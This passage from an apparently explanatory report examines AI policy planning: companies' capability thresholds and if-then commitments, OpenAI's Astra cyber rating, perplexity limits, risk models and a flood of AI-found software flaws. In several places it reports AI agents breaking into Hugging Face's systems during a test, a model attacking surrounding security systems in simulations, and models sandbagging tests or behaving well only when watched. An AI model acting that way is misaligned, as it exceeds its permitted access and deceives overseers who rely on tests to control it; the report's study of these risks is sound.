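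The stress test found that the replacement of abstract work separated mild outcomes from bad ones. This threshold could have served as a signpost, but it was dismissed on the basis of a forecast. The reason for dismissing it has since weakened. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* states that AI systems already surpass experts in some fields. The prediction about unemployment may still hold, because employers can be slow to replace people even when the technology is ready. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) noted in early 2026 that AI's effects were not yet visible in aggregate economic statistics.

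The thesis found that workers' share of national income kept falling in all the scenarios, so a government worried about inequality had a reason to act regardless of how much unemployment it expected.

### Reassessment triggers and trip wires

Sarma and colleagues prepared their review for RAND to help officials use forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text. The researchers supplied the outlines, checked the references and revised the drafts, where they found errors such as citations of nonexistent papers. They ran no simulations, so their claims about robust policies rest on argument.

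The forecasts it covers vary widely with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios rather than planning around the dates.

They then sort policies by how much they depend on timing. Expertise in testing AI systems, monitoring of trends and forums for international coordination would be valuable whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if it is close, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if it is not. Different policies should also respond to different evidence:

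| Policy area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When an AI system demonstrates a dangerous ability, even before its release | A model that can help design pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists |
| Research, computing and talent | Continuously | Programmes take years to pay off, and stopping and restarting them is costly |
| Support for workers | When job losses, wages or productivity change | Officials can measure these effects and adjust their response |

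The rule for workers has the same lead-time problem as a flood barrier. Suppose a government wants better unemployment insurance in place before unemployment reaches 8%, and needs three years to set it up. If AI adds one percentage point a year, the government has to start when unemployment reaches 5%. If AI adds two points a year, it has to start at 2%, which is below the normal rate in most countries, so it should start immediately. Sarma and colleagues accept that governments must build the necessary systems in advance, and that sudden, widespread automation could overwhelm retraining and similar measures.

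They also recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either event should lead planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines. Yet later in the review they warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what crossing one means, and that the right response depends on the circumstances.

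The two positions are compatible if a trigger requires officials to reconsider a question but leaves the answer open. But a reassessment can easily lead only to another reassessment. Sarma and colleagues support their caution by noting that AI passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years without any dramatic change in policy. Those milestones had no response attached, so they provide little evidence about how trip wires would work. If anything, they suggest that officials do not act on a milestone alone, which is a problem for reassessment triggers too.

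The review's own rule for security is also close to a trip wire. The review approvingly cites AI companies' safety frameworks, which require stronger protections for models with specific dangerous abilities. Committing to a response in advance is most useful when the response is fairly clear and there would be little time to debate it, as when a company has to secure a model that could help make a weapon. It is less useful for tax or education policy, where the right response would depend on who had lost work and why.

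Measurement is a further obstacle. Companies are best placed to know how much of their research is done by AI, but they may not want to share the figure, and outsiders' estimates would be far less reliable. A government that relied on the 50% trigger might not learn until well afterwards that it had been reached. Sarma and colleagues therefore want common reporting formats and monitoring more than once a year.

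### A registry of if-then plans

Even if each organisation has good triggers, their responses may conflict in ways that become clear only when someone compares their plans. Suppose thieves steal an AI model and run it on rented computers. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to shut it down, but the provider plans to wait for a court order.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a Scenario Response Registry to find coordination gaps before a crisis. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and a public authority would keep the registry. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and overlaps, and exercises and real incidents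 would be used to update the scenarios. The scenarios could be public, but access to the plans might be limited to the organisations concerned.

Part of the argument comes from experiments on climate cooperation, in which players have to invest together to avoid a catastrophe. Mengesha reports that cooperation collapses when players are unsure where the catastrophic threshold lies or what crossing it would do, even if they would prefer to cooperate. A registry would show participants how others intend to respond but not where the danger begins, so it would remove only part of the uncertainty.

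Companies have reasons to stay out. Fixed triggers limit managers' freedom, and vagueness helps in negotiations with regulators and competitors. Preparing a response also costs the company money, while most of the benefit goes to others. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond would give them a reason to set their triggers high or word them loosely, so the scheme would depend heavily on how strictly the panel and the authority judged the plans.

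Mengesha presents RDM as the alternative to plans that rely on contested forecasts, but does not apply it to the registry. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) also recommends RDM without applying it. It proposes that governments use RDM to choose which of their own emergency capabilities to fund, favouring those that are useful in many futures or offer cheap protection against the worst. Governments would revisit the choice when conditions crossed agreed signposts.

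### Scenarios written by experts

Most scenario work on AI starts with experts instead of simulations. For *Advanced AI* (2025), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues consulted experts, identified the main uncertain factors and combined them into five scenarios, including one in which capabilities level off. Their institute, the Centre for Future Generations, lists the IPCC's socio-economic pathways among its influences. The British government's scenarios for 2030 also draw on research and expert consultation. One of them, "Take-Off", combines substantial growth with widespread job losses and AI systems that do not share human aims.

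These scenarios describe how the world might develop without reference to a particular plan, whereas scenario discovery describes the conditions in which a given plan fails. Experts can include political events that no model represents, and officials can read the five scenarios without training. But five scenarios cannot show where a plan stops working. If a plan survives a scenario with slow progress and fails in one with rapid progress, the threshold could be anywhere between them. Even with five uncertain factors, five scenarios give a *J* of about 1.4 on the sampling measure described earlier, which is below the suggested minimum.

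The same limit applies when analysts call a policy robust because it suits several expert views. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes three views of AI's effect on jobs and argues that there is reason to start acting now whichever is right. That is a good reason to begin, but agreement among three views does not show how a policy would perform in the many futures that none of them covers.

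Several writers on online forums have proposed filling this gap with exploratory models. *Rebooting AI Governance*, part of a series on decision making under deep uncertainty, suggests simulating governments, companies and users as separate agents, each with its own rules of behaviour. An algorithm would then search for policies that do well across tens of thousands of futures. The article sketches how this might work for fairness and existential risk, but contains no results.

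Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, proposes software or a consultancy that would test policy institutes' plans. The main example is a conflict over Taiwan, where TSMC makes advanced chips. Drescher lists three possible Chinese actions, four possible fates for the factories and three precautions that the United States may or may not have taken, each independently of the others. These alone produce 96 combinations, too many to write up by hand. A model could show which combinations call for different decisions, but only if it could represent how governments and companies would behave, which is much harder than representing water flow through a reservoir.

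Drescher also sees two problems familiar from climate planning. Governments keep military and technical information secret, so a signpost may become visible too late to prepare. If many institutes adapt the same model, they may also all overlook the same danger.

When the proposal appeared in June 2026, Drescher knew of nobody doing what it proposed for AI governance. Sytsma's study of automation policy is a clear exception, though it does not cover safety or security. No later study appears to have run a full RDM or scenario discovery analysis of a decision about AI. *Occupational Tasks, Automation* (2025) comes close. It uses machine learning to explore a wide range of economic assumptions, but it discusses interventions only briefly.

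Analysts could base an RDM study on *GATE* (2025), a model that links investment in computing to automation and economic growth. Users can change its assumptions, such as how much computing full automation requires or how well AI and human work complement each other. Analysts would still need to choose the policies to test and decide which results count as failure.

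## Capability thresholds in AI safety policies: what they fix and how they have fared

The simplest way to plan from a threshold needs no simulation. A company can name a worrying ability that an AI system might have, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promise specific protections once a system has it. AI developers call this an if-then commitment.

### What the companies wrote down

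The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will act. The "then" is the set of safeguards it must have in place by the time a model reaches that level, whatever the year. People who expect the ability in 2027 and people who expect it in 2040 can therefore support the same policy.

The AI company Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have now done so. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same idea.

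OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

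Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In the February 2026 version of its policy, a model reaches this threshold if it can "compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". Both companies' thresholds concern what a model can do, which is a hazard, and do not specify how much harm would result.

A threshold like this works as a trigger only if the company can finish the safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy therefore included a buffer: tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale short of the threshold. The buffer served the same purpose as "rate of rise × lead time" in the coastal town's formula. But in October 2024, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer, and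 that it had no technique for predicting one with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. A longer interval requires a larger buffer, because a model has more time to pass the threshold unnoticed.

The companies judge whether their own models have reached a threshold. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only when it considers a model "highly capable" and has cut a significant amount from the public version of its risk assessment. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

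### How Anthropic's thresholds moved

In its first policy, Anthropic linked each threshold to a numbered set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

Anthropic activated level 3 in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet the standard, it built classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. In a post about a later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the commitment had pushed it to develop these defences, and that the cost was reasonable. Also in May 2025, it narrowed the level 3 security standard by excluding theft by sophisticated insiders, a change it described as minor.

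Anthropic found the thresholds themselves "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its Claude models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because a person with the right knowledge may still fail in the laboratory. The results of a long trial that Anthropic supported in a real laboratory were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

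Anthropic added the safeguards despite the doubt. In effect, it acted once it could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, without waiting for proof of one. Flood planners on the Thames similarly draw a band around their projection and decide early. However, Anthropic had also hoped to use its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, and being unable to rule out a danger turned out to be a weak argument for that.

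The threshold for AI research was even harder to apply. Until February 2026, a model reached it if it could do all the work of a junior, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic stated that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for new models whether or not they reached the threshold.

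Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold. The only threshold for AI research in version 3.0 of the policy is the doubling of progress, which Anthropic had previously used to define the next level up. It also stopped promising to publish the case, and instead recommended that all developers make a "strong argument" about safety at that threshold.

Readers then found that, under the new wording, a doubling of progress could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the first. A company using the second reading could have to act much earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of progress is the square root of researchers' productivity multiplied by computing power. Doubling productivity alone would then speed up progress by only 41%, and productivity would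 have to quadruple before progress doubled. Version 3.3, from 26 May 2026, also revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

The Environment Agency fixed the height of each Thames defence and changes only the dates. An if-then commitment has no dates, so a company that wants to revise it has to change the thresholds. This can be justified, since the 2023 policy was written when chatbots could not yet use a computer. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company moved a threshold because it understands the danger better or because its next model was about to reach it.

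### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic had also described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that language in version 3.0, but has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

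The policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, the company will maintain at least its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish an assessment of its models' overall risk every three to six months, and keep a public list of nonbinding safety goals. Some of its earlier commitments are now recommendations, including security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model.

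The main defence is that one company's pause does little good if its competitors continue. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, it would fall behind, lose its ability to do safety research and leave the lead to less careful developers. It adds that a company may be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. RAND's highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible", according to the RAND report that Anthropic cites. Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the old policy gave staff an incentive to conclude that a model had not reached a high threshold, because declaring that it had could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

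The break-even formula from robust decision making, *p\** = *C*/*A*, where *C* is the cost of acting and *A* is the harm avoided if the danger is real, shows why a company might keep one commitment and abandon another. Suppose classifiers cost $50 million and would prevent $10 billion in harm if the danger is real. They are worth building if the probability of danger is above 0.5%, so "we cannot rule it out" is reason enough to build them. A pause that costs $5 billion and would prevent the same harm is worth it only if the probability is above 50%.

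These figures are for society as a whole. If the company would bear only $2 billion of the harm, its break-even point is 2.5% for the classifiers and 250% for the pause, so no evidence could make the pause worthwhile for the company. If competitors would cause most of the harm anyway, the pause prevents less of it, and the break-even point rises even for society. This supports Anthropic's claim that the problem is collective. It also suggests that a voluntary promise to pause was never likely to be kept, whatever the threshold was.

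Williams and Freund make several criticisms. Under the promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else, which a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release will not be. Other companies may treat the change as permission to weaken their own policies. If only regulation can solve a collective problem, they argue, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. The company also still sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

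Williams and Freund are less troubled by the loss of the promise, because they had doubted that Anthropic would keep it and because it always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". In the second version of the policy, Anthropic widened it to any case in which a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, but came to think that a company should be honest about its limits rather than keep commitments it would not follow. That is a reasonable view of the company, but it is a poor result for the idea of deciding in advance, because an important purpose of an if-then commitment is to bind people when acting requires a sacrifice.

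### A threshold that two models reached

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training.

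On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first of its models to reach the threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had only the lower "High" rating. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

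The rating required stronger safeguards during development and before release. They had to stop criminals from using Astra for attacks, and to contain the model if it took harmful actions that nobody had asked for. The second danger had recently occurred at OpenAI, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. After that accident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, its largest pause that summer. The threshold itself led to narrower restrictions and delays.

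OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring are supposed to catch the rest. In a simulation of the test that had led to the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI decided that these safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model, at first limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Reaching the threshold delayed Astra by weeks, and OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, also decided when the delay could end.

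Outside evidence for the rating came on 1 December. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

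| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models. The results bear most directly on the second condition, since the models had to find their own way into a hardened target. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The test therefore shows what the models can do, which is what the threshold concerns, rather than what a member of the public could do with the released version.

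This threshold was much less ambiguous than the one for biology. An evaluator can find out in days, without harming anyone, whether a model can break into a network, but nobody can let a model's advice lead to a real weapon. The test still became obsolete almost at once. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The rating also does not reflect further progress, since both models are "Critical" although the newer one does the job in about a third of the time and for 40% of the cost.

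The record partly supports both sides of the argument over RAND's warning against automatic trip wires. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of deciding that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, which would have been hard if it had first had to debate the threshold's purpose. But it still had to work out, after the model had reached the threshold, how much protection was enough.

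### Agreeing on a limit in advance

Developers who fear losing ground by acting alone could all agree on the same limits. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits for systems that exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, adds that the limits would rise as people's abilities and confidence in safety grew, and that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

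Their suggested yardstick, which they would use alongside other tests, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The tester gives the model a text that it has not seen and records the probability *p*ᵢ that it assigned to each word that actually came next. For *N* words,

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers stop at agreed perplexity values until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

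Like mean sea level on the Thames, perplexity is a single number that could give an early warning, because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the Environment Agency has a simulation that converts sea level into barrier closures, and there is no comparable way to convert perplexity into dangerous abilities. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

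The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the measure but sees two problems. One is that different developers' scores are hard to compare, partly because models predict tokens, which may be words or pieces of words, and each developer divides text differently. Suppose one model treats "sunflower" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1 in 100. Another splits it into "sun", with a probability of 1 in 20, and "flower", with 1 in 5. Both models gave the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 100 and the second has a perplexity of 10. Developers could correct for this by measuring the loss per letter, but they would have to agree on the method and the text.

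The other problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Developers then teach the model to write code or solve scientific problems through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. On OpenAI's chart, perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity would have done little to slow OpenAI for most of that time.

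Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could leave a subject out of pretraining and teach it in the next stage. He also warned that a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

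In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress such a limit would miss. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of ability rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that also held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less, because the developers in Ivanov's data were free to improve pretraining as well, whereas developers under a limit would move money and staff to the stages it does not cover, as Kaplan expects.

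## A threshold-first analysis of an AI decision, step by step

A capability threshold, like a limit on perplexity, applies to the AI model. In decision-scaling, planners set the threshold on something people care about, such as the reliability of Boston's water supply, and work back to the climates that would make it fail. A city that copied the AI companies would promise to act once the region had warmed by 2°C, without working out how that warming would affect its water supply.

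### From harm back to capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI company might similarly require that its model not raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

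In principle, Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds, because these thresholds concern harm to society and put cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same scale. A company that sets capability thresholds without using risk thresholds may accept far more risk in one field than in another. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that needs a low estimate to release its model has a reason to produce one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose their capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

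To get from capability scores to an estimate of risk, a company needs a risk model, which describes the steps by which an ability could lead to harm and estimates how likely each step is. It does the same job as the climate response function. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write that capability scores "are input parameters to a risk model, not the output".

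Suppose a regulator will accept at most one extra shutdown of a water utility a year. Criminals make 500 attempts a year with an AI model, its safeguards stop 90% of them, and the utilities catch 80% of break-ins before any damage occurs. If *q* is the model's chance of breaking in once it is past the safeguards, then

expected shutdowns = 500 × 0.1 × *q* × 0.2 = 10*q*

The capability threshold is therefore a 10% success rate. If the utilities improved enough to catch 95% of break-ins, the regulator could accept a 40% success rate. The right threshold depends on society's defences as well as on the model.

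Multiplying the steps also assumes that they are independent, and Touzet and colleagues warn that work on AI risk tends to neglect dependencies of this kind. Criminals who can get past the safeguards are probably also harder to detect. If the utilities caught only half of these criminals' break-ins, the threshold would fall to 4%.

Nobody yet has reliable numbers for such a model. Touzet and colleagues found that published examples tend to cover a single field and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm. Their list of research still needed includes validated ways to convert laboratory test results into estimates of real-world risk.

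### Fixing software flaws

Some decisions need a much simpler model. Suppose a public body repairs flaws in the free software that hospitals use. It can fix 1,000 flaws a month and receives reports of 600, but AI is making flaws easier to find. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The body wants to avoid a backlog that keeps growing, which happens once reports stay above 1,000 a month. If reports double every *D* months, they reach that level in

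*D* × log₂(1,000/600) ≈ 0.74 × *D* months

Extra capacity takes 12 months to build, so the body can count back from the failure as the coastal town did with its barrier.

| Reports double every | Reports exceed capacity in | Latest start for the extra capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 8 months ago |
| 12 months | 9 months | 3 months ago |
| 24 months | 18 months | In 6 months |

The body has to start now if reports will exceed capacity within 12 months, which will happen if their doubling time is below the decision threshold of about 16 months. Two forecasters who expect doubling times of 6 and 12 months should therefore both advise starting now. The body needs a better forecast only if the plausible doubling times lie on both sides of 16 months.

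Even then, the body doesn't have to be sure. If the doubling time turns out to be 24 months, a body that starts now will finish about six months early. Suppose those idle months would cost $6 million, while finishing late would cost $60 million. The body should then start if it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that the doubling time is under 16 months. If reports might stop growing altogether, the extra capacity could be wasted permanently, and the body would need a higher probability to justify starting now.

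Suppose reports double every 12 months and the body plans to double its capacity to 2,000. If it starts now, the new staff will arrive to a backlog of about 300 flaws, which they can clear within a month. If it starts six months later, the backlog will be about 2,900, and reports will be arriving too quickly for the larger team ever to catch up.

The analysis also shows when the planned response is too small. If reports double every six months, they will reach 2,400 a month by the time the body can fix 2,000. If reports double in less than about seven months, twice the capacity is not enough, and the body needs another plan, such as fixing only the most dangerous flaws.

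The 16-month threshold holds only if the existing staff don't get faster. If AI tools doubled the staff's output every 24 months, the body would have to start now only if the number of reports doubled in less than about 10 months. It should therefore measure its own productivity as carefully as it forecasts the number of reports.

### Flaws found and fixed in 2026

Real figures are available from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. Anthropic reports some of the flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, the volunteers or staff who decide what to fix, and publishes running totals. The table combines figures from three 2026 sources: *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* by the security company VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*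 by Garrity, and *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* by EconoTimes.

| | Late August or early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 2,096 | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human checking as the company's bottleneck. Its models were adding more than 5,000 possible flaws a month, while people reviewed about 600. The invented body has one queue, but here a large queue formed before the reports reached the people who fix the software.

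Skipping the human check moves the work to the maintainers. Reviewers confirmed 94% of the possible flaws they examined. But according to VulnCheck, when Anthropic's automatic scanner sent 34 reports straight to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19, accepted six as minor and had yet to assess nine. A planner who counts only genuine flaws will underestimate the workload, because rejecting a report also takes time.

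The number of fixes is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed patches, almost three times the number marked as fixed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public totals leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own software. VulnCheck calls the 15 additional fixes in about two months a failure, and suspects that an error on Anthropic's site inflates the count of reported flaws. On either count of fixes, maintainers had fixed only a small share of the reported flaws.

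A doubling time calculated from these totals would be almost meaningless. The list of possible flaws grew by about 1,000 a month from May to late August and by more than 5,000 a month after that, but the faster growth may mainly reflect how much software Anthropic chose to scan. Evidence from many organisations is more useful. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. If the old record was set no more than two years earlier, that increase implies a doubling time under 16 months.

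If its own reports followed this pattern, the invented body should start building capacity now, without working out whether the doubling time is three months or twelve. The larger doubt is whether the growth will last, because old software contains a limited number of flaws and the June figures may partly reflect the first thorough search for them. The body could guard against a slowdown by hiring temporary staff before it commits to a permanent expansion.

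Security researchers usually give maintainers time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that the company will cut this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Its reason is that if one model can find a flaw, another increasingly can too. VulnCheck counted two duplicates on Anthropic's public list in September and 1,670 in November.

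The invented body might therefore set a stricter performance threshold and aim to fix every flaw before publication. If reports double every 12 months and it adds no capacity, the wait for a fix reaches 30 days after 14 months and 90 days after about 18. With the shorter deadline, the body would fail about four months sooner, even though reports grow at the same rate.

### Where AI differs from climate

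A reservoir operator can check a river model against decades of records, but nobody has comparable records linking AI test scores to harm. Test performance also may not carry over to the real world. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

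Planners can often avoid this problem by modelling the part of the system they run. The flaw-fixing body needs counts of reports and repairs, not a theory of how AI finds flaws. The same approach could work for hiring, stockpiles and emergency services. It does not help a company decide whether to release a model that might help someone make a weapon, because that decision depends on how the model's abilities could lead to harm.

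Temperature and rainfall were enough to predict the flow of the Niger, but two numbers are not enough to describe AI progress. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that leading systems excel in some difficult fields but still fail at apparently simpler tasks, such as some kinds of counting. An analyst can narrow the problem by studying only the abilities that affect a particular decision, but the analysis, like a climate map, will mislead if it leaves out one that matters to that decision.

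According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025), AI abilities can also appear suddenly. A doubling time assumes steady growth and cannot describe a jump, but a stress test can still show how large a jump the system could absorb. The flaw-fixing body can absorb at most an overnight increase of two thirds, from 600 reports to 1,000. If a single new model could plausibly cause a larger increase, the body needs spare capacity in advance, because no trigger would give it enough warning.

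Rainfall is also easier to measure than an AI model's abilities and behaviour. A model may recognise that it is taking a test and deliberately do badly, so a low score is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. A high score is stronger evidence, because a model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can. A good result on a behaviour test is also weak evidence, since a model might behave well only while it believes someone is watching. Planners can rely less on tests by tracking reported flaws and real break-ins, but break-ins may reveal a dangerous ability only after someone has been harmed.

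Unlike rivers, people and companies react to a planner's threshold. Kolt and colleagues discuss predictions that change what they predict, such as house price estimates that influence house prices. A published trigger could similarly change the number it depends on. If the body promised to expand at 700 reports a month, companies might hold back reports until it expanded, or send more to make it expand sooner.

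Climate planners face a milder version of this problem when people build more houses behind a new sea wall. They can include such reactions in a stress test and choose an indicator that interested parties don't control. Some reactions also help. For example, Anthropic says it agrees on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project.

Another difference is that a city has almost no influence over the global climate, whereas AI developers create the hazard and can slow it down. In robust decision making's framing table, the number of reports would be an uncertainty for a maintainer but partly a lever for Anthropic, which had found almost 38,000 possible flaws and reported only about 5,000. A planner who treats AI progress as beyond anyone's control may overlook the option of asking developers to slow down. But holding back reports does not remove the flaws, and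 the rise in duplicates suggests that others will find many of them anyway.

Finally, AI may change faster than institutions can respond. Kolt and colleagues warn that by the time regulators understand an AI system's effects, it may be too late to intervene effectively. Xavier recommends reviewing AI governance on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months. If reports double every six months, the flaw-fixing body would be receiving about 850 a month by its first quarterly review and 1,200 by its second. If it reviewed its plans only every six months, it would discover the growth after it had fallen behind.

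Shortening the lead time would help more than reviewing more often. If the body paid contractors to be available within three months, it would have to act immediately only if the doubling time were under about four months, rather than 16. An organisation that mainly needs staff, software and computing power can prepare much faster than one that needs a flood barrier, though it has to pay for help it may never use.

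### Whether strategy needs timelines

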